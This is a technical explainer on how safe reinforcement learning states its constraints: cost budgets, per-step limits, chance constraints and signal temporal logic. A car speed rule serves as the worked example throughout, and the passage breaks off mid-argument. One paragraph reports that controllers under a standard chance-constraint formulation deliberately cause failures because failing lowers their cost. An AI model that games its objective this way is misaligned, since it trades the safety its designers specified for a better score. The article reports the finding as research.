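# Signal temporal logic constraints in safe reinforcement learning

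## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what does it usually constrain?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must respect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives the standard definition, describing it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where safety constraints or reasonable performance matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Researchers use signal temporal logic, a formal language for limits on quantities that change over time, to give agents rules that depend on more than a single moment.

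A car learning to drive on a motorway might have to follow this speed rule: whenever its speed goes above 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it must return to 30 or below within five steps. Speed is read once per step, so the rule allows five readings in a row above 30 but not a sixth. This leaves room for a short burst, for example to overtake a lorry.

Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses simpler constraints than signal temporal logic formulas: a budget on total cost, a condition that every state must satisfy, or a cap on the probability of failure.

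### Agents, policies and Markov decision processes

At each time step t, the agent observes a state sₜ, which for the car might include its speed, its position and the gap to the vehicle ahead. It then picks an action aₜ, such as braking or accelerating by some amount. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent's control, produces the next state and a reward, which is a single number. If the aim is to arrive quickly, the reward could be the number of metres the car covers in that step.

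An agent chooses actions using a policy π, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The same policy can produce very different trajectories because traffic is partly random and the policy may be too. Much of the disagreement over safety constraints is about how to treat this variation.

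The agent maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with discounting. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 instead of infinity, and a reward 22 steps away counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one.

Together, these elements form a Markov decision process (MDP), provided that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This condition, called the Markov property, requires the designer to include in the state everything about the past that affects the future. The car's state, for example, needs both position and speed, because if it held only position, the same position and throttle would lead to different places depending on how fast the car had been going.

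Nothing so far stops the car from driving at 50 m/s, and a reward for distance encourages it. The designer could subtract a penalty for speeding from the reward, but would have to guess its size. If the penalty is too small, speeding is still the best policy, and if it is too large, the car may crawl. A constraint lets the designer state the acceptable level of danger directly.

### A budget on expected cost

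The most common constraint attaches a second number to each step, a cost c(s, a), and keeps the expected discounted total within a budget d:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

An MDP with such a budget is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the model to Eitan Altman, whose book on it appeared in 1999. That paper and *SGPC* (2026), which is about making safe reinforcement learning more stable, both still build on the model. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that most CMDP methods work with cumulative cost.

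A speed limit is easy to express this way. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* benchmark, simulated robots have to move as fast as they can under a velocity limit, and the cost is 1 at every step above the limit and 0 otherwise. If the car has the same cost with a limit of 30 m/s and no discounting, a budget of d = 20 allows at most twenty speeding steps per trip *on average*. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, however, a speeding step at t = 200 adds only about 0.13 to the total, so late violations count for much less. Some papers avoid this problem by discounting the reward but not the cost, including *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026).

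This form is popular because cost adds up exactly as reward does, according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). An algorithm can therefore combine the two into one number, r − λc, and train on it with ordinary methods. The designer doesn't have to guess the penalty λ, because the algorithm raises it while the expected cost is over budget and lowers it when the expected cost is under budget.

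The formula's weakness is the expectation E, which averages cost over trips. Suppose the budget is 1, with no discounting, and a policy produces ten equally likely trips. The car never speeds in nine of them, but in the tenth it speeds for ten steps in a row. The average cost is (9 × 0 + 10)/10 = 1, so the policy passes. A second policy speeds for exactly one step in every trip, so its average cost is also 1. Both policies meet the budget, even though the first breaks the speed rule in one trip out of ten and the second never does.

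Better training does not fix this, because even the optimal policy for a CMDP can produce individual trajectories that violate the limit, as Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) point out in *Safe Score Matching*. Tomashevskiy raises the same objection about short bursts of unsafe behaviour in domains where one bad manoeuvre is enough to cause a failure. How much this matters depends on what the cost represents. A budget on the average works well for fuel, since the average is what the operator pays for, but not for collisions, since safe trips do not make up for a crash.

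Only a budget of zero leaves no room for bad runs. Costs are never negative here, so an average of zero means that practically every run has zero cost. But Gu and colleagues warn that a budget of zero can ruin the reward, and for the car it would ban speeding altogether.

### A limit at every step

A state-wise constraint drops the total and puts a condition on each state:

h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every t

The designer chooses h so that it is positive exactly when the state is unsafe. With h(s) = v − 30, where v is the speed, the constraint is a speed cap, and a single reading of 31 fails the trip regardless of the other readings. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, call this "a prominent paradigm" and motivate it by noting that an agent in a CMDP can violate the limit at particular steps and still finish under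 budget.

A state can satisfy the limit even when a later violation is unavoidable. Suppose the limit is a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead, and the car is travelling at 30 m/s with a stationary lorry 40 metres away. The gap is acceptable at that instant, but even braking hard at 8 m/s², the car needs about 56 metres to stop, so no action can prevent a collision. Checking h one step at a time would not reveal the problem until it was too late to avoid it.

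Li and colleagues deal with this by looking at the worst moment of the whole run. For a policy π and a starting state s₀ they define

V(s₀) = maxₜ h(sₜ)

which is at or below zero exactly when the limit holds at every step. The sum in the CMDP has become a maximum, so a good stretch can no longer pay for a bad one. States from which some policy can achieve V ≤ 0 form the feasible region. Inside it, their method maximises reward using only actions that keep the car (or drone, or aircraft) in the region; outside it, the method gives up on reward and reduces the worst violation still to come. On two Safety-Gymnasium velocity tasks it had the lowest cost of all the methods compared, with competitive reward. The strictness belongs to the problem statement, though. The method learns V from data, and learned values contain errors, so Li and colleagues measure how safe the trained policy is instead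 of claiming a guarantee for it.

Requiring a limit to hold at every step is different from requiring it to hold in every run. Wachi and colleagues list a version in which the *expected* cost at each step, averaged over runs, must stay below a threshold. If one trip in ten is speeding at step 50, the expected cost there is 0.1, which satisfies a threshold of 0.2 even though some trips are speeding. The stricter versions in the survey require the limit to hold at every step with probability 1, and they can let the threshold vary over time, as a speed limit does along a road. Policies under these stricter versions usually earn less reward.

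Tomashevskiy tries to turn a budget into a per-step limit while the car is driving. The method divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps, tightens the result in dense or fast-changing traffic, and replaces any action whose cost exceeds it. Across four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The baseline was the same policy without the filter, so the result doesn't show how well a policy trained under a budget would have done. The method suits costs that rise gradually with danger, like Tomashevskiy's distance-based cost, better than costs that are either 0 or 1. If each step of speeding cost 1 and the budget were 20, simply dividing the remaining budget by the remaining steps would give a limit below 1 for most of the trip. This would forbid all speeding until roughly the last twenty steps and then allow it.

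### A cap on the chance of failure

A chance constraint accepts that some runs will go wrong and limits how many:

P( sₜ ∈ C for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here C is a set of safe states and δ is the tolerated probability of leaving it at any point. If C is the set of collision-free states and δ = 0.01, at least 99 trips in 100 must be free of collisions from start to finish. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses this form because many requirements in robotics are naturally expressed as probabilities. Control engineers call this a joint or "mission-wide" chance constraint, as *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes, because a single probability covers the entire path.

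The two speeding policies from before show that a policy can satisfy one constraint and violate another. Let C be the set of states with speed at or below 30 m/s, and let δ = 0.1.

| Policy | Average cost at most 1 | No speeding at any step | No speeding in at least 90% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine clean trips, one with ten speeding steps | passes | fails | passes |
| One speeding step in every trip | passes | fails | fails |

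The chance constraint accepts the policy with the long burst and rejects the one with brief, harmless lapses, because it depends only on how many runs are bad, regardless of severity.

Mestres and colleagues stress that a chance constraint and a cost budget are not equivalent, although a suitable budget can imply the chance constraint. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. The probability that a trip includes an unsafe step is therefore at most the expected number of unsafe steps, and keeping that number below 0.01 guarantees the chance constraint with δ = 0.01. Wachi and colleagues describe this as a conservative approximation. If each failure lasts ten steps, for example, a budget of 0.01 allows a failure in only one trip per thousand, which is ten times stricter than intended.

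Allowing some failures also lets a controller exploit them. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) found that controllers under the standard formulation actively cause violations when failing lowers the operating cost. Across 1,000 simulated runs in one test environment, the runs that broke the constraint had an average operating cost of 0.96, against 16.38 for the safe ones. For the car, the equivalent would be a policy that crashes early in one trip out of a hundred because a short trip burns less fuel. The paper proposes optimising performance over the safe runs only, which raised the average cost of the unsafe runs to 6.85 and removed much of the advantage of failing.

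Another version constrains the probability of staying within the budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires the discounted cost of a run to stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. Ignoring discounting, this could mean that at least 95 out of 100 trips have no more than twenty speeding steps. Unlike the plain CMDP, this limits how many runs can be costly. In the paper, the policy can depend on the run's history as well as the current state, because whether a run is still within budget depends on the costs it has already incurred.

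The speed rule also depends on history, since whether a reading of 31 m/s breaks it depends on the readings around it. A safe set C classifies each state on its own, so it misses such violations. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives a similar example, a vehicle whose *average* speed over some period exceeds a limit, and handles it by labeling whole and partial trajectories as safe or unsafe.

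### Safe after training, or during it

Training produces a long series of policies, and the early ones are usually poor. A constraint on the final policy does not apply to these early policies. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that a policy that is safe after training may still cause harm while it collects experience.

Whether constraint violations during training matter depends on where the agent trains. In a simulator, the car can break the speed limit without hurting anyone. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded drives also takes no risk, since it does not act while learning. Violations become dangerous when the car learns on a real road, which may be unavoidable because good simulators are hard to find. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, reserve the term "safe exploration" for this case and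 require every intermediate policy to satisfy the constraint. They argue that this is almost impossible without some prior knowledge of how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent can discover that an action is dangerous only by taking it. Their method starts with a rough model and a small set of states and actions that the model shows to be safe, gathers data only there, and expands the set as the model improves. It had no violations on classic control tasks, which are much simpler than traffic.

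In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, algorithms that guarantee safety only after training has converged mostly use cumulative cost constraints, while those that guarantee it during training mostly use per-step limits.

The pairing is not strict. Mestres and colleagues cover both budgets and chance constraints, and prove that if the initial policy is safe, then with high probability every later one stays within a small margin of the limit. The guaranteed probability falls as the number of updates grows. Their sense of "safe during training" is also weaker than that of Yang and colleagues. A policy that exactly meets a 1% limit on collisions will still crash about ten times in a thousand practice trips, and training may need many thousands of trips. Those crashes are tolerable in simulation, where Mestres and colleagues trained their policies before running them on a humanoid robot and a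 small drone.

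## How does signal temporal logic state the five-step speed rule?

In signal temporal logic (STL), the speed rule fits on one line:

φ = G[0,K]( v > L → F[0,5]( v ≤ L ) )

Here v is the speed, L is the limit of 30 m/s, and K is the last step at which the rule applies. G means "globally" and F means "eventually" (some papers read it as "finally"). The formula requires that whenever the speed is above L at a step from 0 to K, it drops to L or below within the next five steps. The formula is either true or false for a given signal, which here is the list of speed readings v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on from one trip.

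### From computer programs to speed readings

G and F come from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking computer programs. Its propositions are statements that are true or false at each step. If "fast" is a proposition, the formula G(fast → F ¬fast) requires that whenever the car is fast, it is eventually not fast (¬ means "not"). The formula sets no deadline, so a car that speeds for an hour and then slows down satisfies it.

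When time comes in steps, LTL can express the deadline using its operator X, "at the next step", as ¬fast ∨ X¬fast ∨ XX¬fast and so on, up to five Xs (∨ means "or"). But the formula grows with the deadline. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, point out that "a holds for 100 steps" takes a hundred terms. In continuous time there is no next moment, so this method doesn't work. Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, turn to STL because LTL cannot express time bounds, a claim that is slightly too strong when time comes in steps.

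Ron Koymans's metric temporal logic (MTL), published in 1990, attaches a time interval to each operator, so that F[0,5] means "eventually, within five time units". MTL is undecidable in most practical cases, as *Timed-Automata-Based Verification of MITL over Signals* (2017) notes, which means that no algorithm can settle every question about what a formula allows. Metric interval temporal logic, a restricted version introduced in 1996, makes verification feasible by banning intervals that consist of a single instant, such as "exactly five seconds later".

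Maler and Nickovic (2004) created STL in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* by adding inequalities over real-valued signals to temporal logic. The formula now contains the number 30, so nobody has to define "fast" outside it. Keeping the number also lets us measure by how much a trip kept or broke the rule, a quantity called robustness.

Signal temporal logic was first applied to electronic circuits. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, a later overview by Maler and Ničković, gives the example of a signal x that must always stay between −6 and 6. Whenever a trigger switches on, x must also come within 1 of zero in at most 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. The second requirement has the same structure as the speed rule, in that something must happen within a set time after an event.

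Their software checks one simulated run at a time. It can catch faults but cannot prove that a circuit has none, because a fault may occur in a run that nobody simulated. Reinforcement learning mostly uses STL the same way, to judge trajectories one by one. The undecidability of MTL doesn't prevent this, because it is easy to check whether a formula is true of one finite recording.

### The grammar and what each part means

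Every STL formula is either a predicate or a combination of smaller formulas:

ψ ::= μ | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | ψ → ψ | G[a,b] ψ | F[a,b] ψ | ψ U[a,b] ψ

The vertical bars separate the options. A predicate μ is an inequality about the signals at one step, such as v ≤ 30. It can involve several signals. For example, if g is the gap in metres to the vehicle ahead, g − 2v ≥ 0 means that the car stays at least two seconds behind it. The bounds a and b are whole numbers of steps, with 0 ≤ a ≤ b.

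The table gives the conditions for each kind of formula to be true at step t. The definitions follow *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026), except for implication, which has its usual meaning in logic.

| Formula | True at step t exactly when |
|---|---|
| v ≤ c | the reading vₜ is at most c |
| ¬ψ (not) | ψ is false at t |
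| ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ (and) | ψ₁ and ψ₂ are both true at t |
| ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂ (or) | at least one of ψ₁ and ψ₂ is true at t |
| ψ₁ → ψ₂ (if ... then) | ψ₁ is false at t, or ψ₂ is true at t |
| G[a,b] ψ (globally) | ψ is true at every step from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] ψ (eventually) | ψ is true at one step at least from t + a to t + b |
| ψ₁ U[a,b] ψ₂ (until) | ψ₂ is true at some step t′ from t + a to t + b, and ψ₁ is true at every step from t to t′ |

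A signal satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

In φ, the outer operator G ranges over steps 0 to K, and the window of F[0,5] starts at each of these steps in turn. At step 3 the window covers steps 3 to 8, and at step 4 it covers steps 4 to 9.

Some operators in the grammar can be defined from the others. Maler and Ničković start from "not", "or", "until" and "since", which is the mirror image of "until" for the past, and derive the rest. F[a,b] ψ is "true until ψ" with the same window, where "true" is a condition that always holds. G[a,b] ψ is ¬F[a,b] ¬ψ, because something always holds if its opposite never happens.

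φ does not use "until", but papers define the operator differently, so the definition is worth checking before using it. For example, (throttle ≤ 0) U[0,5] (v ≤ 30) requires the car to stay off the throttle until its speed is back at 30 or below, which must happen within five steps. Under the definition in the table, the car must still be off the throttle at the step when its speed comes back down. Maler and Ničković use a "strict" version, in which the first condition has to hold only between the present and that step, so the car may already be accelerating again at that step.

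This difference matters for (v > 30) U[0,5] (v ≤ 30), which looks like a natural way to write that a burst of speed must end within five steps. Under the definition of Yüksel and colleagues, the formula can never be true, because the speed at step t′ would have to be both above 30 and at most 30. It can be satisfied under the strict version.

### Checking two trips

The formula φ is easiest to build from the inside out. The innermost piece, v ≤ L, is true or false at each reading. F[0,5](v ≤ L) is true at a step if at least one of six readings, the current one and the next five, is at or below L. The implication v > L → F[0,5](v ≤ L) requires this only at steps where the car is speeding. At all other steps, the condition v > L is false, so the implication is true. G[0,K] requires the implication to hold at every step from 0 to K.

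Here are two trips with L = 30 and K = 6. They differ only slightly, but the second breaks the rule.

| Step | Trip A: speed | Trip A: implication | Trip B: speed | Trip B: implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | true | 29 | true |
| 1 | 31 | true | 31 | **false** |
| 2 | 33 | true | 33 | true |
| 3 | 34 | true | 34 | true |
| 4 | 33 | true | 33 | true |
| 5 | 31 | true | 32 | true |
| 6 | 30 | true | 31 | true |
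| 7 | 29 | – | 30 | – |
| 8 | 28 | – | 29 | – |
| 9 | 28 | – | 28 | – |
| 10 | 29 | – | 28 | – |
| 11 | 29 | – | 29 | – |

In trip A, the car goes above the limit at step 1, and the window for that step covers steps 1 to 6. The reading at step 6 is exactly 30, which counts as within the limit, so the implication is true at step 1. The same reading makes it true at steps 2 to 5. It is also true at steps 0 and 6, because the car isn't speeding then. The implication is therefore true at all seven steps that G[0,6] covers, so trip A satisfies φ.

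In trip B the car's speed drops back to 30 or below one reading later. The window for step 1 now contains 31, 33, 34, 33, 32 and 31, all above 30, so the implication is false at step 1. It is true at step 2, whose window extends to step 7, and at every later step, but φ is still false because G requires the implication to hold at every step.

### How much of the trip must be seen

The table runs to step 11 although the rule applies only up to step 6. Readings after step 6 matter because a burst that starts late still has five steps to end. Researchers call the number of future steps that may be needed to judge a formula its horizon. Ikemoto and Ushio define it recursively, so that anyone can work it out from the formula alone:

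- hrz(μ) = 0 for a predicate, which depends only on the current reading
- hrz(¬ψ) = hrz(ψ)
- hrz(ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂) = hrz(ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂) = max( hrz(ψ₁), hrz(ψ₂) )
- hrz(G[a,b] ψ) = hrz(F[a,b] ψ) = b + hrz(ψ)

An implication ψ₁ → ψ₂ is shorthand for ¬ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂, so it follows the rule for "or". Their list doesn't include "until", but by the same reasoning its horizon is b plus the larger of the two inner horizons.

For the speed rule, v ≤ L has horizon 0, so F[0,5](v ≤ L) has horizon 5 + 0 = 5. The implication has horizon max(0, 5) = 5, and G[0,K] adds K:

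hrz(φ) = K + 5

With K = 6, the horizon is 11 steps, so twelve readings, including the one at step 0, are always enough. The lengths of nested windows add up this way at any depth. In the circuit example, the signal must reach the band within 600 time units of the trigger and then stay there for 300, so the horizon is 900 time units after the trigger.

The horizon of K + 5 steps is a worst case. Both trips above were decided at step 6, trip B because the sixth reading in a row above 30 had just arrived, and trip A because the reading of 30 met every requirement still open. The full horizon is needed when the car is still speeding at step K and takes all five allowed steps to slow down. A recording that stops before step K + 5 can leave the formula neither true nor false.

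### Five readings, and not a sixth

The two trips suggest that φ comes down to the length of each run of speeding, and this is easy to prove. Suppose φ is false. Then at some step t between 0 and K the implication is false, which means that vₜ > L and that no reading from vₜ to vₜ₊₅ is at or below L. Those are six consecutive readings above L. Conversely, if six consecutive readings above L start at a step t between 0 and K, the implication is false at t, and so φ is false. Therefore:

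φ is false exactly when six consecutive readings above L start at some step from 0 to K.

A run of five consecutive readings above L satisfies the rule. If the run starts at step s, it ends at s + 4, and the reading at s + 5 is not above L. That reading comes at most five steps after each step of the run.

The rule doesn't cover a run that starts after step K, whatever its length. It also doesn't cover anything before step 0, so a car that is already speeding when the recording starts is allowed five more readings above the limit.

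### Forms that are equivalent, and one that is not

The condition v > L in φ turns out to be redundant:

G[0,K]( v > L → F[0,5](v ≤ L) ) is equivalent to G[0,K] F[0,5](v ≤ L)

The two formulas are equivalent because the parts inside G[0,K] agree at every step t. If vₜ > L, the "if" part of the implication is true, so the implication is true exactly when F[0,5](v ≤ L) is. If vₜ ≤ L, the implication is automatically true, and F[0,5](v ≤ L) is also true because its window starts at 0 and so includes the current reading.

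The shorter form is convenient because many learning methods accept only part of the grammar. Ikemoto and Ushio, like Yüksel and colleagues, allow G or F applied to single-step conditions inside an outer G, but they do not allow a formula there that joins a bare inequality to an F, as the implication does. The shorter form fits both grammars unchanged.

A third way to write the rule uses the link between G and F:

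G[0,K] ¬G[0,5](v > L)

The formula means that no unbroken run of six readings above L begins at any step from 0 to K. It restates the result of the previous proof.

Now change one digit in the shorter form, so that the window starts at the next step instead of the current one:

G[0,K] F[1,5](v ≤ L)

Any signal that satisfies this also satisfies φ, since a return to L within steps 1 to 5 is also a return within steps 0 to 5. The reverse does not hold. The new formula is false whenever, for some t from 0 to K, all five readings from vₜ₊₁ to vₜ₊₅ are above L. Five in a row are now too many, and the car may have only four. (There is one exception: a run of five that starts at step 0 itself passes, because no earlier step exists at which the formula could fail.)

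In trip A, the car is traveling at a legal 29 m/s at step 0, and the next five readings are 31, 33, 34, 33 and 31. The trip satisfies φ but violates the new formula at step 0 because, without the "if", the formula requires a legal reading within the next five steps even when the car isn't speeding.

The formula G[0,K]( v > L → F[1,5](v ≤ L) ) is equivalent to φ. Its window matters only when the current reading is above L, so leaving that reading out of the window changes nothing. A designer can either drop the condition v > L or start the window at 1 without changing the rule, but doing both shortens the permitted run above L from five readings to four.

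### What the deadline adds

Without its time bounds, the rule becomes G( v > L → F(v ≤ L) ), which says that whenever the car exceeds the limit, it eventually slows to the limit or below. This rule is less strict than φ, and it is also a different kind of property. Computer scientists call φ a safety property and the unbounded rule a liveness property.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. A *safety* property informally means that something bad never happens. Formally, every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the property. A *liveness* property informally means that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies the property.

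"Eventually slow down" is a liveness property. If a car has driven at 50 m/s for a thousand steps and every later reading is 29, the complete sequence satisfies the formula. The same is true after any number of steps at 50 m/s, so no finite recording can show that a driver broke this rule. Alpern and Schneider call such requirements "leads-to" properties (any event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another) and class them as liveness whenever the second event is possible.

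The five-step deadline makes the rule a safety property, because after six consecutive readings above 30, no later reading can undo the violation. A monitor in the car can report the violation at the sixth reading, and it only has to count consecutive readings above the limit.

Alpern and Schneider's definition covers every continuation, including those that no car could drive. A car at 60 m/s on its fifth reading above the limit hasn't broken the rule yet, because the next reading could be 30, even if the brakes couldn't slow the car that quickly. A violation can therefore become unavoidable some time before it appears in the readings, as it did for the car approaching the stationary lorry.

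*Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) classifies the requirement that a response come eventually as a liveness property, but says that requiring it within a fixed time has "many characteristics of safety". The wording is cautious because a deadline can expire only if time moves on. An infinite series of readings at 0, ½, ¾, ⅞ of a second and so on never reaches one second, so a five-second deadline never expires and no finite part of the recording shows a violation. Henzinger deals with this by defining safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time. The problem cannot arise with one speed reading per step, because each reading advances time by one full step.

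The speed rule's second number, the end point K, makes it possible to confirm that the car has kept the rule, whereas the five-step deadline makes it possible to catch a violation. If the rule applied forever, even a million steps without a violation would not prove that the car would keep it on the next step.

| Formula | Can a finite recording refute it? | Can a finite recording confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
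| G[0,K]( v > L → F[0,5](v ≤ L) ) | yes | yes |
| G( v > L → F[0,5](v ≤ L) ) | yes | no |
| G[0,K]( v > L → F(v ≤ L) ) | no | yes |
| G( v > L → F(v ≤ L) ) | no | no |

The formula in the third row has an end point but no deadline, so it requires only one legal reading at step K or later. Such a reading confirms the formula immediately, but no amount of speeding can refute it, because a legal reading could still follow.

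### Which rules an agent can learn

A learning agent has only finite recordings, and Yang, Littman and Carbin asked for which LTL formulas these are enough. They used a common standard from learning theory, "probably approximately correct" learning. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. After sampling some number of transitions, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose satisfaction probability (the chance that a trajectory satisfies the formula) is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the algorithm must work in every environment with finitely many states and actions.

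An algorithm of this kind exists if and only if some fixed number of steps always decides the formula. Only the first row of the table above meets this condition. The second row is a safety property, and a monitor would catch every violation of it. It is still not learnable in this sense, because a finite deadline is not enough without a finite K.

The argument for the negative half uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. Each attempt at one action has a small probability p of moving the agent to a good state h, and each attempt at the other has the same probability of moving it to a bad state q. Otherwise the agent remains in g. Once it reaches h or q, it stays there forever. The two environments are identical except that the actions have swapped roles, and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. For the car, g could be ordinary cruising,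 the actions could be two cruise-control settings, and q could be a throttle permanently jammed open.

Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, it has no evidence about which action is which, and in at least one of the two environments it will choose correctly no more than half the time. After N samples, the probability that it has seen no such transition is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The failure rate in that environment is therefore at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

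N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 1,609 samples when p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p = 0.000001. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. A wrong choice is disastrous even when p is tiny, because an agent that repeats the wrong action forever ends up in q with probability 1.

A finite horizon removes this last step. Suppose the rule applies for only 1,000 steps and p is again one in a million. The wrong action then has a probability of about 0.001 of leading to q within that time. If the tolerance ε is 0.01, both actions are good enough, so the agent doesn't need to tell them apart. Events too rare to show up in training are also unlikely to happen before the rule expires. To prove the positive half in general, Yang, Littman and Carbin extend the state with the memory needed to judge the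 formula, turn satisfaction into a reward over a fixed number of steps, and apply an existing algorithm with a guarantee for such problems.

They also ran several published algorithms for LTL objectives on the two-environment problem, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell, which matches the theorem's prediction.

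Prior knowledge can make a guarantee possible again for an unbounded formula. For example, if the designer knows that every possible transition in the environment has a probability of at least 0.001, then p can't be arbitrarily small. Alternatively, the algorithm can output the ε it has reached, although this may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

The theorem's guarantee for φ has three limits. It covers only finitely many states, so it applies to the car only after someone has divided speed and position into a finite grid. "Near-optimal" means close to the best that any policy could do, so if even the best policy can keep the speed rule in only 60% of trips because of traffic, an agent that keeps it in 59% counts as near-optimal. The guarantee also covers only the final policy, not the agent's behaviour during training.

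## Why can neither a speed cap nor a cost budget express the rule?

The car violates the speed rule φ when six consecutive readings are above 30 m/s. A single reading doesn't show how long the car has been speeding, and speed caps and cost budgets evaluate only one state or one step at a time, so neither can detect a violation. Both can detect it if the state also includes a count of consecutive readings above 30 m/s.

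### A cap is either too strict or too loose

A cap at 30 m/s rejects a trip with a single reading of 31, although φ allows five such readings in a row. Raising the cap to 35 lets the car overtake a lorry, but also lets it drive at 34 all day.

A more elaborate list of permitted speeds doesn't help. If 31 is on the list, a car that holds 31 for the whole trip passes the check but violates φ. If 31 is not on the list, a trip with one reading of 31 fails the check even though it satisfies φ. The same is true of every other speed above 30.

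A condition on pairs of consecutive readings cannot allow a burst of five readings at 31 while forbidding a burst of six. The burst of five consists of a step up from 29 to 31, four steps from 31 to 31, and a step down to 29. The burst of six only adds another step from 31 to 31, which the condition must already allow.

A cap at 30 guarantees that the car satisfies φ, but it also prevents the short bursts above 30 that the rule was written to allow.

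### The same speed can leave different actions open

Suppose two cars pass the same point on a road at 31 m/s. One is on its first reading above the 30 m/s limit, and the other is on its fifth. The first car may hold its speed for four more readings, but the second must be at 30 or below by the next one. A policy whose only inputs are position and speed can't distinguish the two cars, so braking would slow the first unnecessarily and holding speed would make the second break the rule.

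A policy without memory can brake at random, but this works less well than counting readings. Suppose the policy slows to 30 with probability p after each reading above the limit and otherwise holds its speed. A burst reaches a sixth reading if the policy fails to brake five times in a row, which has probability (1 − p)⁵. To keep this below 1%, p must be at least 0.60, and the average burst then lasts only about 1.7 readings. A policy that counts readings can use all five every time and never break the rule.

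### Ten speeding readings in three orders

A budget adds up cost over the whole trip, but it is no better than a speed cap at detecting a long burst, as the following three trips show. Each has thirteen readings, starts and ends at 29 m/s, and has ten readings at 31 with a single dip to 29 among them. The rule's end point K is at least 6, so that the rule covers every run.

| Trip | Readings at steps 0 to 12 | Step of the dip | φ |
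|---|---|---|---|
| 5+5 | 29, five at 31, 29, five at 31, 29 | 6 | true |
| 4+6 | 29, four at 31, 29, six at 31, 29 | 5 | false |
| 6+4 | 29, six at 31, 29, four at 31, 29 | 7 | false |

Let the designer choose any cost that depends on the speed before a step, the action, and the speed after it. Only three kinds of step occur in these trips: up from 29 to 31, down from 31 to 29, and hold at 31. Each trip has two steps up, two steps down and eight holds, so without discounting the total is always

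2c(up) + 8c(hold) + 2c(down)

The three trips cost exactly the same. Whatever the cost function and whatever the budget, the budget accepts all three or rejects all three.

### Discounting does not separate them either

With discounting, a step from t to t + 1 has weight γᵗ, so the time of the dip affects the total. To see how, start from a trip with no dip, which stays at 31 from step 1 to step 11, and call its discounted cost T. A dip at step k changes only two steps of that trip. The step into the dip becomes "down" instead of "hold", and the step out of it becomes "up" instead of "hold". The new total is

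total(k) = T + γᵏ⁻¹[c(down) − c(hold)] + γᵏ[c(up) − c(hold)] = T + Bγᵏ

where B = [c(down) − c(hold)]/γ + c(up) − c(hold), which doesn't depend on k.

As k increases from 5 to 7, γᵏ shrinks, so the total either only rises or only falls, or stays the same if B = 0. Trip 5+5 has its dip at step 6, so its cost lies between the costs of 4+6 and 6+4 or equals them. Any budget that allows 5+5 therefore also allows at least one trip that breaks the rule.

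For example, if each reading above the limit costs 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 5.59 for 4+6, 5.64 for 5+5 and 5.70 for 6+4. A budget of 5.65 correctly rejects 6+4 but wrongly accepts 4+6.

### Using several budgets

A designer could set a minimum cost of 5.62 alongside the budget of 5.65, and only 5+5 would pass. A CMDP allows this because it can have several budgets, and a minimum is a budget with the signs reversed.

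But other trips defeat any number of budgets. Take twelve readings at 31, split into three runs by two dips, again with 29 at each end. Trips 4+4+4 and 2+5+5 keep the rule, and 3+6+3 breaks it. Their dips come at steps 5 and 10, 3 and 9, and 4 and 11 respectively. By the same reasoning as before, each trip costs a constant plus B times the sum of γᵏ over its two dips, and for every γ between 0 and 1

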